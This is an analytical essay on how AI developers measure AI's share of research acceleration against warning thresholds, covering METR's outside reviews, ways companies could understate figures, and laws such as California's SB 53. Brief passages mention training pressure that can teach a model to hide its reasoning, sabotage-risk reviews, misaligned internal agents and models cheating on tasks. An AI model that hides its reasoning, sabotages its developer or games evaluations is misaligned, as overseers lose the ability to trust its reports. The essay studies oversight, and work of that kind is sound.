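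OpenAI made a different type of claim in September 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Applying this definition doesn't require dividing credit between AI and staff, because it describes what a system can do, not what share of the progress it caused. A company could have such a system and hardly use it, or run thousands of copies while its experiments waited for chips. OpenAI adds that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't speed up as much.

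| Measure | What counts towards AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, April | Significant help from AI with an identified advance | No such help found |
| Anthropic's merged code, May | Lines that Claude wrote | More than 80% |
| R&D Automation Index, August | Tasks that Claude led | 26% |
| R&D Automation Index, August | Tasks that Claude did alone | 0% |
| METR's investigation, October | The part of the faster pace due to AI help | About 80% of the gain |
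| OpenAI's research intern, September | Well-defined tasks that a system can do under direction | Goal reached, according to OpenAI |

The two figures of about 80% are unrelated, since one is a share of lines of code and the other is a share of an increase in speed.

### Which division fits the feedback loop

The invented example includes three possible measures of AI's part in the feedback loop that warning levels are meant to detect, and each has some merit.

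Crediting AI only with what it could do alone suits the most extreme version of the danger, in which AI systems improve themselves with hardly any people involved. While AI alone produces very little, staff can still stop the process or change its direction. This method is closest to Anthropic's substitution route, where the test is whether models could replace the whole research staff. By this standard, the evidence is still fairly reassuring. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

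The share of progress that AI could produce alone can stay small while research accelerates a great deal. Suppose the next model produces 2 units alone and 27 with the same team. Progress is now 2.7 times what the staff would achieve without AI, up from 1.8 times. The share that would disappear without AI has risen from 44% to 63%, but the share that AI could produce alone has risen only from 6% to 7%, so a developer tracking only the second share would see almost no change.

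METR raised this problem in its review of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had addressed the possibility in April. It expected a dramatic acceleration to require either an AI that could replace at least many senior researchers or one with extreme specialised skills that staff would readily notice, because so much talent and computing power were already devoted to improving models.

The autumn evidence weakens that expectation. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the pace had nearly doubled while people remained in control and used AI mainly as an assistant. METR's central estimate is still just under 2 and its range is wide, so the April argument could still hold for a larger acceleration, but it now gives much less reason to wait for signs of replacement before looking for a speedup.

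The Shapley value is the best choice when a company needs shares that add up to 100%, such as when it explains how much of a good year came from AI, new staff and more chips. It also stops a developer from counting the same joint gain under several causes. But it splits that gain equally because equal treatment seems fair, and fairness doesn't affect how soon the next model arrives. In the example, someone who read the AI's 25% Shapley share as the loss from removing it would expect the team to keep three-quarters of its output, when it would keep only 56%.

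Estimating how much progress would remain without the AI is therefore the best match for the loop, where the question is how much sooner the next model arrives because AI helped to build it, given the company's actual staff and chips. This method credits AI with gains that also needed people. That would be unfair in a dispute over a patent or a bonus, but it is appropriate for a warning level, because the gain disappears if the AI does.

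An estimate of this kind covers only one moment, but a feedback loop depends on how AI's contribution grows from one model to the next (see Greenblatt's reply about Mythos Preview). If successive models make research 1.2, 1.4 and then 1.8 times as fast as without AI, every figure is below 2, but the added speed doubles with each model. A developer that reported only whether the speedup had passed 2 would miss this growth.

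## What outsiders can check, and when a low figure becomes a false statement

A managed figure and an honest low estimate can be the same number, and there are too few AI developers for accounting's statistical tests, so outsiders have to look at how the developer arrived at its figure. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- The developer fixed its method before anyone saw the results.
- It published every defensible variant it had calculated.
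- It kept the same method from model to model, or showed what each change did to the figure.
- Somebody else repeated the measurement and got a similar result.

### What the published record allows

Fixing the method early matters because a developer that tries several methods and publishes the lowest result is much more likely to get under a threshold. Suppose a developer's true pace is 2.1 times the old one, and its warning level is 2. It has five defensible methods, each of which gives the true pace plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A method chosen in advance gives a figure below 2 about 37% of the time. If staff run all five and publish the lowest, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%. Real methods share much of their data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

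Anthropic has fixed some of its choices in advance. It has used the same pass marks for its research tasks in successive system cards, and it described its method for the slope ratio in April. But it reworded the warning level shortly before two determinations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the danger of models undermining their developer, but two of its recommendations would help here too. It advised Anthropic to predict its models' performance more often before testing, and to say more clearly what evidence would have changed its conclusion. A developer worried about secrecy could leave a dated protocol with a reviewer and publish it later.

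Anthropic's record on publishing variants is good in places. It published the whole range of slope ratios for Mythos Preview and both kernel results for Opus 4.6, but no new ratio for Mythos 5. Outsiders can credit a company for the variants it publishes, but they can't see any that it calculated and left out.

Changes of method are easier to check, provided the developer measures one model both ways. If a developer changes its method five times, and each change is as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, all five will lower it once in 32 cases. Anthropic has published a few of these comparisons. Fixing the processor for its training task made Mythos Preview look much better, and fixing the context-length bug barely changed Opus 4.6's result. The July change to the warning level went the other way, because it narrowed the cases that count. Three changes in mixed directions don't suggest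 a pattern, but they are too few to rule one out.

The cut-off date is also part of the method. Mowshowitz notes that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card put Anthropic's speedup at 1.5 or more in September, while METR's November figure of 1.9 counted newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. A company that finishes a training run every month or two can change its figure noticeably by moving the cut-off a few weeks, using the same formula.

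Outsiders can already repeat measurements on released models. On November 20, METR published its own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The larger problem is that the most important models are not public. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That interpretation no longer holds once the internal models are included. So a careful outsider with no reason to understate anything could have produced a lower figure than someone inside the company, and only a reviewer with access to the company's data could have corrected it.

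### The terms of outside review

METR has done most of the published outside work on research speedups, and its terms have changed from one review to the next.

In the 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that METR's access to the model was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. Another was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the skills its autonomy and AI-research thresholds measure. These assumptions bear directly on whether the model was under-tested, but METR can't publish Anthropic's answers. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication it had completed one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies.

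METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its own report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR also received Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models, but could not directly verify them. A reviewer can therefore catch a careless answer by asking for details, but may still have to accept figures it can't recompute.

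METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It was about the risk of misaligned agents inside the companies rather than research speedups, but it showed that competitors could agree to take part in the same exercise.

| Subject of METR's work | What METR saw | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers and one interview | Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing |
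| Agents inside four companies, February to March 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | METR stated that, apart from what it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions |
| Research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report | Non-public evidence, including the staff survey's questions | Anthropic could veto the whole review, but did not, and redacted nothing |
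| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Anthropic's research speedup, November 2026 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

A company's veto over a review can distort the record even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a draft to get it published. If the company does use it, readers never see the blocked review. Anthropic reduced this second problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it never came out. METR wanted later agreements to cover redactions only, and the November terms moved in that direction.

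The narrower power, to redact, mattered more in practice. Anthropic redacted nothing in the spring, when it could have stopped the whole review, but in the autumn it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly where the gaps are, but they can't repeat the analysis. This is still much better than an unmarked gap, because METR would know if a developer redacted only the evidence of a faster pace.

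METR also has interests of its own. It takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to fifteen evaluations of particular models or groups of models. The developer was a partner in twelve, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A reviewer that depends on a company for future access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, much as an auditor does. METR still published its judgement that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, which suggests that this pressure hasn't silenced it.

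Review also takes time, and new models come out so often that a thorough review is usually about the previous one. METR began its official review of the February Risk Report on March 6 and sent Anthropic the final versions on April 27. By then Mythos Preview was out, and the review explicitly didn't apply to it. The speedup investigation took eleven weeks, during which Anthropic finished training at least one more model.

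### What changed in the autumn

Outside testing remains uneven. Critics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card listed no outside tester for self-improvement, though METR did test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, under the terms above. In September, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, and its findings were consistent with the company's. Such agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right and that nothing obvious was left out. It is weaker evidence that the company's measurement choices were sound, because a reviewer who relies on the company's data and definitions will tend to share its blind spots.

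Anthropic also promised in September to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that the work behind METR's November report began well before that promise and is separate from it. Embedded evaluators could solve the timing problem, since they would already be there when staff choose a scaffold or a breakpoint. They would help outsiders much less if the company kept the right to redact their findings.

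Later that month, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such an auditor could trace a published number back to the records behind it, which METR has rarely been able to do. But auditors check accounts against a standard, and no common standard for a research speedup exists. Until there is one, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own method, even if someone chose that method because it gives low figures.

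### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and contains two bans that bear on speedup figures:

- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, may make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

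Neither ban covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The second ban matters more for speedup figures. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the outcomes of a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Faster research is not on that list, although it could bring all of these dangers closer. But when a company's framework has a warning level for research acceleration, a finding that the level has not been met is a statement about compliance with the framework. Anthropic's framework does not use the share of code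 that Claude writes, so a misleading claim about that share would fall under other laws, such as those protecting investors.

The exception covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith. An honest officer who relied on a test that no competent colleague would trust might fail on reasonableness, while one who picked a respectable method because it gave the wanted answer might fail on good faith. Like the accounting definition, the law's treatment of a managed figure therefore depends on why the method was chosen. Unlike researchers and journalists, the Attorney General can demand internal documents and question staff. SB 53 also protects employees who report certain dangers or violations, and it requires a company that redacts its published documents to keep the unredacted information for five years.

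Other rules focus more on disclosure and testing than on false statements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits, which could compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework. In the European Union, companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to testing models well enough to limit the risk of underestimating them, and they send a report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office. The public sees at most a summary of that report.

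### Three cases

A developer that tests a model with an ordinary scaffold and reports both the score and the scaffold is making a true statement. The statement would become misleading if the developer presented the score as the most the model can do. If nobody at the company knew of a better scaffold, its good faith isn't in doubt, and the question is whether competent testers would have looked for one. If staff had already seen the model pass a warning mark with another scaffold, claiming that it had not reached that mark would be plainly dangerous. Anthropic published both of its kernel results, so it did not come close to making such a claim.

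California's ban applies only to statements, so a developer could avoid it by under-testing its model and saying very little. The European code covers that gap because its signatories promise a certain quality of testing whether or not they publish the result. An auditor in Illinois could also report under-testing if the developer's framework promised thorough elicitation.

An undisclosed variant is a harder case. Suppose a developer calculates slope ratios of 1.86 and 4.3 for the same model, depending on the breakpoint, and publishes only the first, saying its pace is below 2. The published number is correct, so a regulator would have to argue that leaving out the second made the statement misleading, and that the omission was material because readers would have judged the company's compliance differently. The strongest evidence would be a message showing that somebody dropped the 4.3 because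 it was above 2. The developer's best defence would be a document, dated before the test, that named the breakpoint, so fixing the method in advance protects an honest company as well as its readers.

Anthropic's August Risk Report contains a real example of a similar statement, "less than a factor of 2", for what METR calculated as 1.97. Both versions lead to the same finding under a threshold of 2, but a reader who knew the exact number would probably have expected the threshold to be crossed soon. It is debatable whether that makes the phrase misleading. Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to conceal the number.

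Of the three cases, only the February survey involves a false sentence. Anthropic counted one respondent as a no although that person had never directly answered. The error was probably not material, since one missing answer among sixteen would hardly have changed anyone's view of the model. METR rated it a significant problem with the information in the report, but not one that affected the conclusion. Anthropic also seems likely to have acted in good faith, because Anthropic itself told METR about the unanswered question. If it had then refused to correct the sentence, the case for good faith would have been much weaker.

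So the law would be easiest to apply to the case with the smallest effect. The weak scaffold and the missing variant could each move a result across a warning level without making any published sentence false. A ban on misleading statements can cover them, but enforcing it requires evidence of what the company knew. Rules about how to measure could be enforced without that evidence.

### Rules that would narrow the choices

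Regulators have already met this problem with training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Several laws impose duties above a set amount of compute, which gives developers a reason to count narrowly. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that had helped to train V3. The figure could be accurate and still mislead anyone who wanted to know the full cost of building the model.

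Casper and colleagues propose seven counting principles. Several of them would carry over to speedups:

| Principle for cost and compute | Possible rule for speedups |
|---|---|
| Count everything the project used, including abandoned branches | Report every scaffold, benchmark set and breakpoint that staff tried |
| Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable | Allow a judgement about AI's share of progress, with a range and a reason |
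| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | Publish or deposit the steps from raw scores to the final figure |
| Let cost and compute each trigger duties independently | Let the pace of progress and the replacement of staff each trigger safeguards |
| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | Replace saturated tests on a fixed schedule |

Anthropic's policy already has something like the fourth rule, since either substitution or dramatic acceleration is enough to meet its threshold. With separate triggers, a developer who wanted a low result would have to lower both figures. The first rule would do the most to prevent managed figures, because choosing whichever of five methods gives the lowest figure is pointless when the table shows all five.

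Casper and colleagues exempt work that only reduces risk to society, so that companies have no reason to cut it, and admit that the boundary is hard to draw. A speedup standard would have the same difficulty separating out AI's share of progress. A deeper problem is that a speedup compares the company with a hypothetical version of itself, whereas compute could in principle be metered. Common rules could make two developers' figures comparable and make changes of method visible, but they could not make the figures accurate.

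In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that describe how companies do their research, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, how companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital such as chips instead of people. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. They rate headcount, the division of computing power and the capital share as relatively easy for companies to track.

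Such numbers are attractive because they come from payrolls and invoices rather than anyone's impression of a model, but they still leave room for choice. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on research computing has a capital share of 75%. If it classifies $1 billion of that computing, which runs its coding agents, as an ordinary office expense, the share falls to 67%. The share could also rise because chips became more expensive, with no change in automation. These numbers too would need a rule on what counts as research spending, though accountants have long experience of writing such rules.

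The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it would reveal commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues accept that some metrics are too sensitive to publish, and suggest sharing these only with auditors or government officials, or publishing totals for the whole industry. Totals protect companies less well when few companies report. If three developers report to a regulator that publishes the average, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other two. A full account of where the speedup comes from would also help competitors go faster, as McCandlish argued. That objection is much stronger against publishing methods than against publishing results. Anthropic let METR publish a central estimate, an interval and AI's approximate share of the gain while keeping the reasons secret, so the headline numbers can evidently be published.

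Rules can also distort what they measure. Casper and colleagues repeat the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that any statistical relationship breaks down once people use it for policy. A developer that must report a fixed index has a reason to leave certain skills out of its training, or to hold back a model until after the reporting date. Bausch & Lomb similarly changed its shipments to improve its accounts. If the rules fixed the benchmarks and cut-off dates but let the company decide when a model counts as finished, the company could use that decision to manage the figure.

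Finally, a binding standard would keep officers from using useful judgement. A standard written in 2025 would probably have relied on tests that models passed in 2026, and officers would have had to report results they knew to be worthless. Infobae reports that METR treated the twelvefold productivity gain from Anthropic's staff polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and because individual gains don't add up to a company's speedup. A rule that gave staff surveys a fixed weight would have treated those answers like any others.

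One compromise is to set a default method and let developers depart from it if they publish both results and explain the difference. METR did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing the time horizon from its standard rule for handling cheating alongside the much longer ones from two other rules.
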